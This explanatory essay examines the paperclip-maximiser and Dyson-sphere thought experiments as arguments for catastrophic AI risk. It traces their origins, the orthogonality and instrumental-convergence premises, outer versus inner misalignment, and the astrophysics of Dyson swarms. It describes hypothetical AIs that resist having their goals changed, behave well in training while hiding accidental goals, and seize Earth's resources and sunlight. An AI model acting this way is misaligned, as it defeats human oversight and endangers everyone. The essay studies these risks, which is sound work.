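# The paperclip-maximiser and Dyson-sphere scenarios as arguments for catastrophic AI risk

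## The two scenarios and the argument they serve

The paperclip maximiser and the Dyson-sphere scenario are thought experiments in which an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than any person destroys humanity without hating it. The first AI turns the Earth into paperclips, and the second takes the sunlight that life on Earth needs. People who worry about AI use these stories to argue that a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goal would endanger everyone, however harmless the goal sounds. Critics answer that people who make this argument assume most of what they need to prove.

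### The scenarios

In the paperclip scenario, programmers build a superintelligent machine but make a mistake in designing its goals. As a result, its only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it uses all its ability to plan, invent and persuade to do so. As the philosopher Nick Bostrom told it in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the machine converts first the whole Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. The conversion kills people along with all other life. The machine also resists any attempt to change its goal, because with a different goal it would make fewer paperclips.

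The other scenario starts later, when superintelligent machines already run an industry in space. They want energy for some unspecified purpose, so they build a Dyson sphere around the Sun. This is a shell, or more plausibly a cloud of orbiting collectors, that captures much of a star's light. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) used the scenario in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* to answer people who expect a superintelligence to leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He notes that the Earth covers about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sky as seen from the Sun, so leaving a gap in the shell to keep the planet lit would reduce the machines' energy by roughly that share. Yudkowsky argues that they would not give up even that little unless something in their goals gave them a reason to, and so the Earth would go dark.

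### The terms

A superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense, is an intellect that far outperforms the best humans in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. A chess computer does not qualify because it is good at only one thing. A corporation can do things no individual can, but Bostrom does not think it is integrated enough to count as an intellect. A superintelligence is misaligned if its goals conflict with what its makers, or people generally, intend. It can be misaligned without malice or malfunction. The paperclip maximiser, for example, works perfectly but has a goal that nobody wanted it to have.

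Both stories depend on the distinction between final and instrumental goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve something else. For the paperclip machine, paperclips are the final goal, and steel, electricity and its own survival are instrumental. In the Dyson-sphere story, sunlight is instrumental and the final goal is unspecified.

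To make talk of goals precise, decision theorists use a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number so that an agent can rank outcomes. Actions rarely have certain results, so the agent weights each number by its probability. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, give the simplest case: an outcome with utility U and a 10% chance of happening counts as 0.1 × U. Summing over every outcome o that an action a might have gives the action's expected utility:

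EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

A maximiser is an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose its utility is the number of paperclips. A plan that yields 1,000 paperclips for certain has an expected utility of 1,000. A plan with a 1% chance of a million paperclips and a 99% chance of none has an expected utility of 10,000, so the maximiser picks the second plan. Only paperclips count towards utility. If the second plan also poisons a river, the poisoning affects the maximiser's choice only if it changes the expected number of paperclips.

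The harm at stake is existential catastrophe, which Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines as the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent loss of most of its prospects for a good future. He lists extinction as one of four forms, along with permanent stagnation, a technologically mature civilisation with flaws that nobody can repair, and a promising civilisation that later ruins itself. A paperclip maximiser that outlived humanity would arguably be intelligent life from Earth, so on this definition the catastrophe would strictly be the loss of a good future rather than extinction. Everybody dies in both scenarios, but a machine that kept people alive but powerless for ever could also be an existential catastrophe.

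### Possibility, mechanism, forecast

Writers have used these scenarios to show that something is possible, to illustrate a mechanism, and to forecast what will happen, and each use needs different evidence.

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom first brings up paperclips to make a claim about possibility. He writes that it seems "perfectly possible" to have a superintelligence whose only goal is something arbitrary. He is arguing against the habit of assuming that artificial minds will have human motives, and one coherent example, however silly, is enough for that purpose. To refute him, a critic would have to show that such a machine could not exist, not just that nobody would ever build one.

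As an illustration, the paperclip story shows how a goal that isn't itself harmful can lead to harm. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, a 2014 article about Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, presents it this way. The article says science fiction has taught people to expect a hostile organisation that programs software to conquer the world, whereas the paperclip example has no such villain. The forum LessWrong's reference entry, *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, extends the lesson to systems that competent designers build without malice. The illustration succeeds if the same mechanism applies to the goals that real systems might have, but the story alone cannot establish whether it does.

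The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, goes further and forecasts human extinction. Its essay *The Problem* (2025) describes extinction as the default outcome if governments do not halt the development of superintelligence, and MIRI's research leadership puts the probability at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response. MIRI declines to predict in detail what the machine would do, and its forecast does not involve paperclips. By contrast, the economist Joshua Gans treats the paperclip story itself as a prediction in *AI and the paperclip problem*. He finds that it depends on some important assumptions and that the world is less likely to end this way than non-economists believe.

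Another objection applies only to forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no proper foundation. Insurers can count past car accidents and poker players can calculate odds from a precise model, but nobody has a comparable record or model for superintelligence, and the estimates vary by orders of magnitude. The objection is as serious for a confident estimate near zero as it is for MIRI's 90%, but it doesn't affect Bostrom's claim about possibility.

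When people mix these uses, they talk past each other. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, reports that the evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why so intelligent a machine would not work out that preserving ecosystems is a better goal than making paperclips, and switch. Häggström answered that this would contradict the thought experiment, because a machine that switched would never have been a paperclip maximiser. Its goal would always have been something like "make paperclips until a worthier goal turns up". The answer works as a defence of the scenario's possibility, provided that a machine without such an escape clause is coherent. But Lindenfors's question is also a fair one to ask about a forecast, which depends on how many of the superintelligences people might actually build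 would lack that clause. Stipulating the goal of an imagined machine can't settle this, so Lindenfors could be right about the machines people will build even if Häggström is right about the one in the thought experiment.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, explicitly disputes the forecast. He accuses pessimists of mistaking "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for definitive proof. He objects most to the hidden assumption that an AI model must pursue one coherent, narrow goal, which he says Anthropic's researchers do not see in practice. He denies that misalignment is inevitable, or even probable, from first principles, but he calls it a real risk and thinks that coherent, destructive behaviour could arise in several other ways. Readers disagreed about whom he was answering. In a LessWrong discussion, *On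 the Adolescence of Technology*, one commenter defended him against the accusation that he had attacked a straw man.

### The argument in six premises

Yudkowsky has a related complaint. When he argues that machines would not spare the Earth its sunlight, people reply that the machines will love humanity as parents love a child. When he argues against parental love, he expects to hear that the solar system is large. Yudkowsky asks readers to check each step on its own, whatever they think of the conclusion. The argument behind both scenarios has six steps:

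1. A superintelligence can have a final goal that is worthless to people.
2. Training may well give it one.
3. More resources serve most such goals.
4. Nothing in the goal tells the machine to stop.
5. The machine can gain the power to take what it wants.
6. Taking it kills people, and nothing makes the machine spare them.

If all six hold, whoever builds a superintelligence may well cause human extinction. The argument does not cover whether anyone will build one.

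Premise 1 rests on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends it as a claim about which minds are possible, and adds in a footnote that it does not cover how easily engineers could give a machine a particular goal. Premise 2 has to address that question. Developers might specify or reward the wrong goal (outer misalignment), or training might produce a system whose goal differs from the one they specified or rewarded (inner misalignment). MIRI considers inner misalignment the more basic problem, arguing that developers do not yet know how to put any chosen goal into a superintelligence.

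Premises 3 and 4 are easy to confuse. Premise 3 is a case of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals share some instrumental goals, such as survival and acquiring resources. It explains why a machine would seek more resources than it has, but not why it would never have enough. Premise 4 is meant to explain that, and giving the machine a finite goal does not obviously defeat it. In a footnote, Bostrom imagines a maximiser with the goal of making 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can still spend resources on checking repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less expected utility than the one before, but the machine continues as long as no other action would add more. A satisficer, an agent that accepts any option that meets a set standard, might behave differently.

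Premise 5 concerns ability. MIRI asks readers to picture, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. Premise 6 contains two claims, and the second does not follow from the first, because a machine whose projects are deadly to people by default might still have some reason to avoid harming them.

Earlier versions of the argument are shorter. The one Häggström defends, from the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, has two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of Bostrom's book, has three main claims about the machine, covering its power over the Earth's resources, orthogonality and instrumental convergence. Neither version has a separate premise about what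 training produces, whether the machine would stop, or whether it would spare anyone. Amodei's doubt about single narrow goals belongs mostly under premise 2 of the longer version, and Yudkowsky's point about sunlight under premise 6, so the shorter versions have no obvious place for either.

Separating the premises also shows how likely each must be for a forecast of disaster to be probable. Premise 2 implies premise 1, since whatever happens must be possible, so only five premises need separate estimates. If each has a 90% chance of holding given the ones before it, all five hold with a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 59%. At 70% each, the figure drops to about 17%, and to reach 90% overall they would have to average about 98%. These numbers are only examples, and they cover only this one route to disaster. MIRI maintains that many different paths lead to extinction, in which case the failure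 of one premise here might not prevent it.

Neither scenario gives any evidence for premise 2, on training, or premise 5, on power. The paperclip story helps premise 1 most, because a universe of paperclips is plainly not what a wise machine would choose. It illustrates premise 3 only in an easy case, since paperclips are made of metal and more metal helps to make more of them. Extending the point to "most goals" needs a separate argument. The story assumes premise 4 by giving the machine the goal of making "as many as possible". The first half of premise 6 follows almost directly, since a machine that converts the whole planet also converts the people on it, and the second half follows from giving the machine no other goal. Bostrom's version attributes the machine's goal to a programming blunder, which is different from a failure of training.

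The Dyson-sphere story also takes premise 1 for granted. It never names the machines' goal, so nobody can dismiss it by pointing out that no company wants a paperclip maximiser. It illustrates premise 3 better than the paperclip story does, because nearly every project uses energy. It bears most directly on premise 6, because the machines do not spare the Earth even though doing so would mean giving up very little sunlight. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the story assumes premise 4. He writes that it contains "an implicit lemma" that at least one superintelligence will go on to take all the sunlight instead of settling for a few gigawatts, and he argues for that separately. Premise 5 never comes up, since machines that can enclose the Sun have already won any contest for power.

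## The paperclip maximiser: its origin and two readings

Yudkowsky wrote about paperclips a few months before Bostrom's 2003 paper appeared, and he has since claimed the idea as his own. He also maintains that many people took a different lesson from it than the one intended. Bostrom's machine has a goal that somebody designed badly, while Yudkowsky's has a goal that nobody designed. This difference matters more than who gets credit, because a precaution against one problem may do nothing about the other.

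### Who used the example first

On 11 March 2003, Yudkowsky wrote to the Extropians mailing list, where enthusiasts for future technology argued about superintelligence. He described the hostile AIs he had in mind as having only "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He did not explain the paperclips or present them as a new idea.

Bostrom presented his paper that summer at a systems-research conference in Baden-Baden, Germany, held from 28 July to 2 August. Archived copies of his website show that he put the paper online between 29 July and 5 August. By these dates alone, Yudkowsky was first by more than four months.

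The dates don't settle who had the idea first, though. Conference papers are usually due months in advance, so Bostrom may have written his before March. The two men also knew each other's work. Bostrom cites Yudkowsky twice in the paper, once on whether an AI could talk its way out of confinement and once on friendliness as a goal, but he credits nobody for the paperclips. Perhaps he had nobody to credit, or didn't think a passing example needed a reference.

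Yudkowsky's claim to the idea is fairly cautious. Asked about it on Sam Harris's podcast in 2018, he answered, "As far as I know, it's me." In 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find an older message he remembered sending, in which people lose control of an AI's utility function, which turns out to be best satisfied by tiny molecules shaped like paperclips. Nobody has publicly produced one, but this is weak evidence against him because searches of the old archives have been patchy. One search dated the first paperclip discussion on SL4, a list Yudkowsky founded, to June 2004, but he was already using the example there as a familiar one on 15 February 2004, in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*.

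The LessWrong wiki's editors first credited the paperclip maximiser to Bostrom, then to "conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom (circa 2003)", and finally to Yudkowsky alone. Such conversations would explain why both men were using the same odd example within months of each other, but the entry cites no record of them.

Whoever first thought of paperclips, Bostrom had publicly made the argument behind the example four years earlier. In March 1999 a member of the Extropians list wrote that he couldn't imagine a superintelligence caring about anything as prosaic as its supply of atoms. Bostrom (1999), in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, asked why not. If the machine were better off with our atoms than without them, "however slightly", everyone could be dead unless people had made sure that it was ethical. Both the paperclip and the Dyson-sphere scenarios rely on this mechanism. Elsewhere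 on the list, Bostrom told Yudkowsky, who then expected superintelligences to be bound by any objective moral truth, that he was not at all certain that superintelligence implied being moral.

### What Bostrom used paperclips to argue

Bostrom first mentions paperclips in a list of ways in which superintelligence differs from earlier technologies. He makes his claim about what is possible there, and gives a pleasant example before the paperclips. Humans are rarely willing slaves, he writes, but a superintelligence could have serving humanity as its highest goal and have no wish to rebel. He does not yet mention converting the Earth into anything.

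The conversion comes later, where Bostrom asks whether to speed up or delay the development of superintelligence. He lists ways people might fail to make it philanthropic. Its creators might have it serve only themselves. A well-meaning team might make "a big mistake in designing its goal system", and he returns to the paperclip machine as an example. A subtler mistake might produce a false utopia, a world that looks desirable to people today but has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing. The paperclip goal is the crudest error in this list, and a false utopia would be much harder to notice in advance.

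Despite the danger described in this passage, the overall risk seemed lowest to Bostrom if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He reasoned that somebody would probably build it sooner or later, and that it could protect people from other dangers, such as weapons made with advanced nanotechnology. MIRI shares his view that a superintelligence with the wrong goal would be deadly, but now asks governments to halt work on superintelligence.

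Bostrom's remedy was to choose the right top goal at the start. He argued that a friendly goal would last for the same reason that the paperclip goal would. He limited the argument to machines with a definite goal structure and a clearly identified top goal, which humans may not have, and he took this limit as a reason to build superintelligence with such a structure. Developers have since turned instead to training large neural networks on examples and rewards, and no line of code specifies the finished system's goals.

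Bostrom's 2003 text is vaguer than most retellings. It describes only a mistake of some kind and a machine that ends up with paperclips as its goal. Nobody in it asks for paperclips or owns a paperclip factory. In the version that Gans attributes to Bostrom's 2014 book, someone programs an AI with the goal of producing paperclips and switches it on. The browser game *Universal Paperclips* has much the same story. People who know this version naturally take the moral to be that we should be careful what we ask for, and Bostrom gives a similar warning that "we need to be careful about what we wish for". This is the outer reading, in which the makers gave the machine the wrong goal.

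### From paperclips to squiggles

In Yudkowsky's reading, the AI's makers ask for something sensible. He wrote in December 2018 that the original idea was an "utter alignment failure" that leaves a superintelligence with a utility function that looks random to people. The things that yield the most utility per gram happen to be tiny molecular structures resembling paperclips. In a longer account of how this might happen, a company trains a research AI to do something like obey orders safely. It sometimes misbehaves, and the developers train away every fault they can see, but less visible faults survive. Once the system understands its developers well enough to predict what they will reward, its good behaviour reveals little about its goals. The developers make it more powerful, and it reshapes the world around a goal that arose by accident during training.

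The phrase "utility per gram" explains why the objects are so small. If a utility function counts copies of some structure, and each copy needs m grams of matter, then a machine with M grams can make M/m copies, so it does best by making m as small as the function allows. An ordinary paperclip weighs about a gram. A clip-shaped speck of a thousand iron atoms would weigh about 10⁻¹⁹ grams, so a gram of iron would make roughly ten billion billion of them. A machine with such a goal would not need a paperclip factory, and its specks would look like paperclips only by coincidence.

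This is why LessWrong's editors renamed the idea. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* now uses the term "molecular squiggles" and explains in a historical note that Yudkowsky meant the example to illustrate inner misalignment. The new name stops readers from imagining a careless paperclip manufacturer. It also makes it easy to forget that Bostrom drew his own lesson from the paperclip maximiser in his paper, and that this lesson doesn't depend on what Yudkowsky meant.

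The early documents do little to confirm that the inner reading came first. The March 2003 message contains no hint of where the paperclip goal came from. The SL4 message of February 2004 fits the plainer reading better. Keith Henson, another member of the list, had suggested that the machine might think about what paperclips are for, switch from metal to plastic, and end up making magnetic media. Yudkowsky answered by asking what any of that would matter to a mind that only wants paperclips. He added that if you want something besides paperclips, "you should not build a paperclip optimization process, of course". Here the paperclips are ordinary ones, and the builder seems to have chosen them as the goal. Yudkowsky may have been using the example loosely, but nothing in these two messages would have made a reader think of squiggles.

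By 2006 Yudkowsky was plainly writing about failures of training. He circulated a draft chapter on AI and global risk in which he criticised the computer scientist Bill Hibbard's proposal to use supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards. In their exchange, which Hibbard (2006) posted under *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky argued that the problem he had described was general to both methods. Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky had not demonstrated a general problem.

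The 2008 chapter contains another of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI that ends up "tiling the galaxy with tiny smiling faces". This goal seems more benign than making paperclips because smiles usually accompany happiness, but a powerful enough machine can produce smiles without making anyone happy, including by rearranging the faces of living people. The example fits either reading, depending on what the makers did. If they told the machine to maximise smiles, they specified the wrong goal. If they rewarded it for making people happy and it learned to pursue the shape of a smile instead, the training produced a goal they had not specified.

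### Why the remedies differ

The two failures need different remedies. A perfect written statement of what the makers wanted would prevent Bostrom's disaster if the machine adopted it as its goal, but the squiggle machine would remain a danger because it never adopts the statement. If the makers instead had a perfect method for giving a machine any goal they chose, the squiggle machine would no longer be a danger, but a team that chose its goal badly would still cause Bostrom's disaster, and more reliably.

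People who worry mainly about outer misalignment therefore work on what to ask for. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that the makers need not define everything themselves, but could ask the superintelligence to work out how they would judge an outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time. This is a sensible way to guard against a badly worded request, but it does not help against inner misalignment, because it relies on a machine that already has the goal of carrying out the request as its makers meant it.

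People who worry mainly about inner misalignment need either a way to find out or control what training has produced, or a design that is safe even if training goes somewhat wrong. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, argues for the second in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He wants an AI that has no values about how the world should be, not even good ones, defers entirely to its human operators, lets them modify it and doesn't care if they shut it down. He expects any grander preference, even one that people share, to become distorted as the AI repeatedly improves itself. Bostrom, by contrast, argued in 2003 that a friendly machine could be relied on to stay friendly. Developers would still have to train deference into Harms's system, and that training could also go wrong. Deference may still be the safer target if a system that has learned it imperfectly lets its operators correct the rest.

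Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the squiggle idea into its current form in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training gives AI systems alien drives, which look harmless in familiar conditions but lead to catastrophe once the systems become more powerful or meet unfamiliar situations. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*. He grants that the concern has "real force" but finds it less worrying than they do, especially for systems of intermediate ability, which he thinks could help to make later systems safe. His main reason is that developers don't need to build an AI whose long-term aims would still be acceptable if it pursued them as hard as possible. On this view, an AI with somewhat strange motives could still be safe, as long as it was not trying to steer the whole future by them. He disagrees with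 Yudkowsky and Soares largely about whether developers can build very capable systems that don't try to do this.

### Perverse instantiation and infrastructure profusion

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom sorted such disasters into three types by what the machine does. The wiki of the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, summarises them. In perverse instantiation, the machine satisfies its goal in a way its programmers did not intend. In infrastructure profusion, it turns large parts of the accessible universe into infrastructure that serves some goal, and so prevents humanity from realising its potential. Mind crime is the mistreatment of computer processes that matter morally, and neither the paperclip story nor the Dyson-sphere story depends on it.

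A machine that was told to make people smile and fixed their faces in a grin would be a case of perverse instantiation. Bostrom's paperclip machine of 2003 fits infrastructure profusion better, since it fills space with "paperclip manufacturing facilities". A more careful instruction might rule out the fixed grins, but infrastructure profusion is harder to rule out this way, because the machine may deliver exactly what its makers asked for and do all the damage in the process.

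The outer and inner readings concern how the machine came to have its goal, so they do not correspond to these types. A machine could fill the galaxy with factories because a programmer wrote a bad goal or because training produced a strange one. The squiggle machine is hard to place among the 2014 types. It goes against its programmers' intentions, but it satisfies a goal they never chose, and much of what it makes is the end product rather than infrastructure.

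### The machine that wanted a proof

Infrastructure profusion is easiest to see in an older relative of the paperclip story. People ask an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that would set the best possible limit on how far the count of prime numbers can stray from a smooth estimate. The AI turns all the matter in the Solar System, or in some versions only the Earth, into computronium, hypothetical matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, and kills everyone in the process.

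The story is usually attributed to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who may well have told it first, but the evidence is thin. The LessWrong wiki's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says only that the idea, in slightly different words, "possibly originates" with him, and gives no text or date. It refers readers to Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a long technical report on how to design benevolent machines, for a fuller discussion. Bostrom cites that report in his 2003 paper, so the Riemann machine was probably in circulation by the time his paperclip example appeared.

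The Riemann machine is a better illustration than the paperclip machine in one respect. Mathematicians had wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for more than 150 years, so nobody can object that no sane person would ask for it. The goal is also finite, like an order for exactly one million paperclips. One might expect the machine to stop when it has finished, but in the story it takes the Solar System because it has not finished yet.

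The request was met on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separate checking programs had accepted the proof.

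The Riemann hypothesis was evidently proved without turning the Solar System into computers, so a machine whose only goal was this proof could have achieved it without harming anyone. The story was therefore wrong to assume that the proof would need so much computing power, but this matters little because a harder problem can replace it.

The proof does not test the mechanism that the story illustrates. The machine in the story has the proof as its final goal, chooses its own means and can seize whatever matter it wants. Claude was working with a mathematician, and Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stresses that Alpöge guided it extensively over months. Alpöge gives Claude more of the credit, writing in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, that it "far outpaced me near the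 finish line". Claude did not have the power to take over the Earth's resources on either account, so the fact that it didn't do so is very little evidence about a machine that could.

Yudkowsky thinks the proof is alarming for a different reason. In a post that Mowshowitz also quotes, he calls the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything that can be definitely tested, including improving AI. If he is right, machines with the abilities the thought experiments assume may be closer than most people believed. That would make the question of their goals more urgent but would not help answer it.

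The proof does offer a small, harmless example of the gap between a request and what people want from it. Mathematicians had asked for a proof, and most had also hoped to understand it. According to Torres's (2026) digest of the first reactions, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released only the code. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres quotes, expected that mathematicians "won't be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean" and that distilling the ideas would take years.

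## The Dyson-sphere scenario: energy, construction and effects on Earth

The Dyson sphere came into arguments about AI from astronomy. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson, in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, suggested a way to find alien civilisations that send no signals. He expected any civilisation that astronomers could detect to be millions of years old and to have grown until it ran short of matter and energy. To estimate those limits, he used our solar system as a model. At 1% a year, population and industry would grow a trillionfold in about 3,000 years. Taking Jupiter apart would use as much energy as the Sun radiates in 800 years. Jupiter's mass, spread over a sphere at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, would form a layer two or three metres thick, which could hold living space and the machinery for using the sunlight. Astronomers would then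 see a dark object that gave off as much energy as the hidden star, but as infrared light.

Dyson argued only that this might have happened elsewhere, writing, "I do not argue that this is what will happen in our system." Yudkowsky's scenario places the project around the Sun, and the demand for more energy comes from machines instead of a growing population.

### Why a swarm

Dyson's paper mentions "a spherical shell", which many readers imagined as solid. In a reply to letters the same year, quoted in *Dyson Spheres* (Wright, 2020), Dyson called a solid shell or ring "mechanically impossible". He had meant a loose swarm of objects, each on its own orbit. In an interview for Web of Stories, he said he regretted using the phrase "artificial biosphere", which science-fiction writers had turned into a rigid structure.

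A solid shell would have trouble staying in place. The gravity of a uniform hollow sphere cancels out inside it, so the shell and the star exert no net force on each other, even when the star is off-centre. A shell nudged by a comet would drift until it hit the Sun, unless engines pushed it back. The shell would also have to bear its own weight in the Sun's gravity, which compresses a shell of radius r and density ρ with a stress of GMρ/2r, where G is the gravitational constant and M the Sun's mass. Thickening the shell would not reduce the stress, because its weight would increase in proportion. For iron at the Earth's distance, the stress is about 3.5 × 10¹² pascals, more than ten times what perfect chemical bonds could withstand.

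Objects in a swarm avoid both problems because each one falls freely around the Sun as a planet does. Builders can also start small, since every collector produces power as soon as it is in orbit.

### The Earth's share of the sunlight

Yudkowsky's figure of 4.5 ten-billionths comes from simple geometry. By the time sunlight reaches the Earth, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd², where d is the distance from the Sun to the Earth. The Earth, with radius R, catches the light that would fall on a disc of area πR². Its share is therefore

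πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

for R = 6,371 km and d = 149.6 million km. The Sun's total output is 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts (W), so the Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W. Harry (2026), in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, gives the same figure, as 173,000 terawatts.

The opening that keeps the Earth lit could take up much more than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the swarm, depending on the design. A gap of that minimum size would have to follow the Earth round its orbit, whereas a permanently open ring could stay still because the Earth would always face some part of it. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is 2R/d radians wide, and a ring of that width covers R/d of the sphere, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵. This is about 94,000 times the area of the moving gap, but still less than one part in 20,000 of the sphere.

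Freely orbiting collectors cannot leave a ring permanently empty in the plane of the Earth's orbit. Every orbit around the Sun lies in a plane that passes through the Sun, so every collector crosses the Earth's orbital plane twice on each circuit. The builders could time the orbits so that nothing crosses in front of the Earth, or turn each collector edge-on as it passes. They could also use foils so light that the pressure of sunlight holds them up against the Sun's gravity, so they do not need to orbit. Lacki (2026), in *Dust to Dust*, credits the engineer McInnes with a design that uses such foils, but warns that they could lose their balance if their steering or reflectivity deteriorated.

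Both figures also depend on treating the Sun as a point, although from the Earth it is a disc half a degree across. For light from the whole disc to reach the whole Earth through a thin swarm at Mercury's distance, the hole would have to be about 860,000 km wide. It would take up about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the swarm's area, and an open ring of the same width would take up about 0.7%. Most of the light passing through would miss the Earth, and the builders could catch it with more collectors farther out, so the minimum loss remains 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output in principle. But a simple design that spared the Earth could lose tens of thousands of times more light than the usual figure. The loss would still be small, and whether a machine would accept it depends on the machine's goals.

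### Taking Mercury apart

The best-known construction plan comes from *Eternity in six hours* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Like Dyson, they were writing about aliens. They argued that a civilisation only somewhat more advanced than ours could spread to other galaxies, which makes it more puzzling that we see no sign of any. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does, including self-reproduction, and to automate any task they can perform.

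In their plan, automated machines set up one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power mines and electromagnetic launchers that throw material into space, where factories turn it into collectors. The collectors orbit the Sun at about Mercury's distance and send their power back to the planet, so the mines can work faster and supply still more collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg make four further assumptions:

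- A third of the sunlight that hits a collector reaches Mercury as useful power.
- A tenth of that power launches material, at about nine million joules per kilogram. The rest goes into processing or is lost.
- Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.
- Turning material into working collectors in the right orbits takes five years.

Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, comes to 3.9 kg per square metre, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. "Eternity in Six Hours" calls this ample for thin reflecting film on a stiff frame.

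These assumptions make growth very fast. A square metre of collector in Mercury's orbit receives about 9,000 W of sunlight and delivers 3,000 W, of which 300 W goes into launching. That is enough to launch the material for another square metre in less than three days, or for about 670 more in five years. The swarm has to grow from one square kilometre to 4.2 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres, and six of these five-year cycles, thirty years in total, are more than enough.

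In Armstrong and Sandberg's fuller model, the cycles overlap and gradually merge into smooth growth, and Mercury is completely dismantled in 31 years and 85 days. Most of the mass leaves in the last four years. They give no doubling time, but the whole expansion amounts to about 55 doublings. If the last collectors take five years to reach their orbits, the swarm doubles every seven or eight months on average. Earth would be barely affected at first, because at that rate the swarm blocks only 1% of the sunlight about four years before it blocks all of it.

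The energy assumptions have little effect on this schedule. If each square metre could supply enough energy to build only 67 successors, the simple calculation would need about nine cycles, or 45 years. The five-year processing time matters much more. If it were fifty years, the project would take more than two centuries. Armstrong and Sandberg defend five years only by noting that it is much longer than Mercury's 88-day orbit. This shows that there is time to move the collectors into place, but it is little evidence of how fast a factory could make them. The schedule therefore depends on their assumption about automation, for which they offer general arguments but no factory design.

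Mercury may also be an awkward place to start. Smith (2021), in *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, notes that iron makes up only about 1% of the planet's crust, since most of it is in the core, and that surface temperatures range from about −170 °C to 450 °C. He prefers Mars, which is easier to reach from Earth. Within fifty years of the start of construction, his swarm of 5.5 billion satellites would supply about 18 terawatts, roughly what humanity used in 2019. A machine using the Sun's whole output would need a far larger swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg had anticipated the shortage of iron and accepted that the first collectors might need other materials. Harry also thinks a swarm made from Mercury could take only decades to build.

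"Eternity in Six Hours" takes its title from the time a finished swarm would need, using all its power, to launch probes to every galaxy within reach. The 15-tonne probes would travel at 80% of the speed of light and brake with nuclear-fusion rockets. About 760 million galaxies are reachable at that speed, and the swarm would send two probes to each to allow for losses. Each probe would carry a 30-gram machine that could build copies of itself and eventually another swarm. Nobody can build such a machine, although Armstrong and Sandberg point out that an acorn weighs about a gram and grows into a factory for more acorns. If the machine weighed 500 tonnes, their upper limit, the launch would take 11,400 years. That is still very short on a cosmic timescale, so the scenario of a machine filling space with factories doesn't depend on the lighter design.

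### Waste heat at Mercury

The mines on Mercury would need power delivered to the planet, and most of it would become heat there. The essay *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* finds that if the Sun's whole output arrived and turned into heat, the surface would have to reach 97,000 K to radiate it away.

That test is too harsh, since the last collectors would start work only after the planet had gone, but the plan also fails a gentler one. Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. If nearly all of this work happens in the last four years, the launchers need about 1.4 × 10²² W. They get only a tenth of the power sent to the planet, so the planet receives about 1.4 × 10²³ W. If the other nine-tenths becomes heat, the surface settles at about 13,000 K, more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface. The essay's most heat-resistant material, tantalum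 hafnium carbide, melts at about 4,000 K.

The builders would have to slow down. Suppose that the launchers are better than Armstrong and Sandberg assumed, and produce only as much heat as useful work. The time to lift the whole planet then depends on how hot the surface can safely get:

| Surface temperature | Heat that Mercury can radiate | Time to lift the whole planet |
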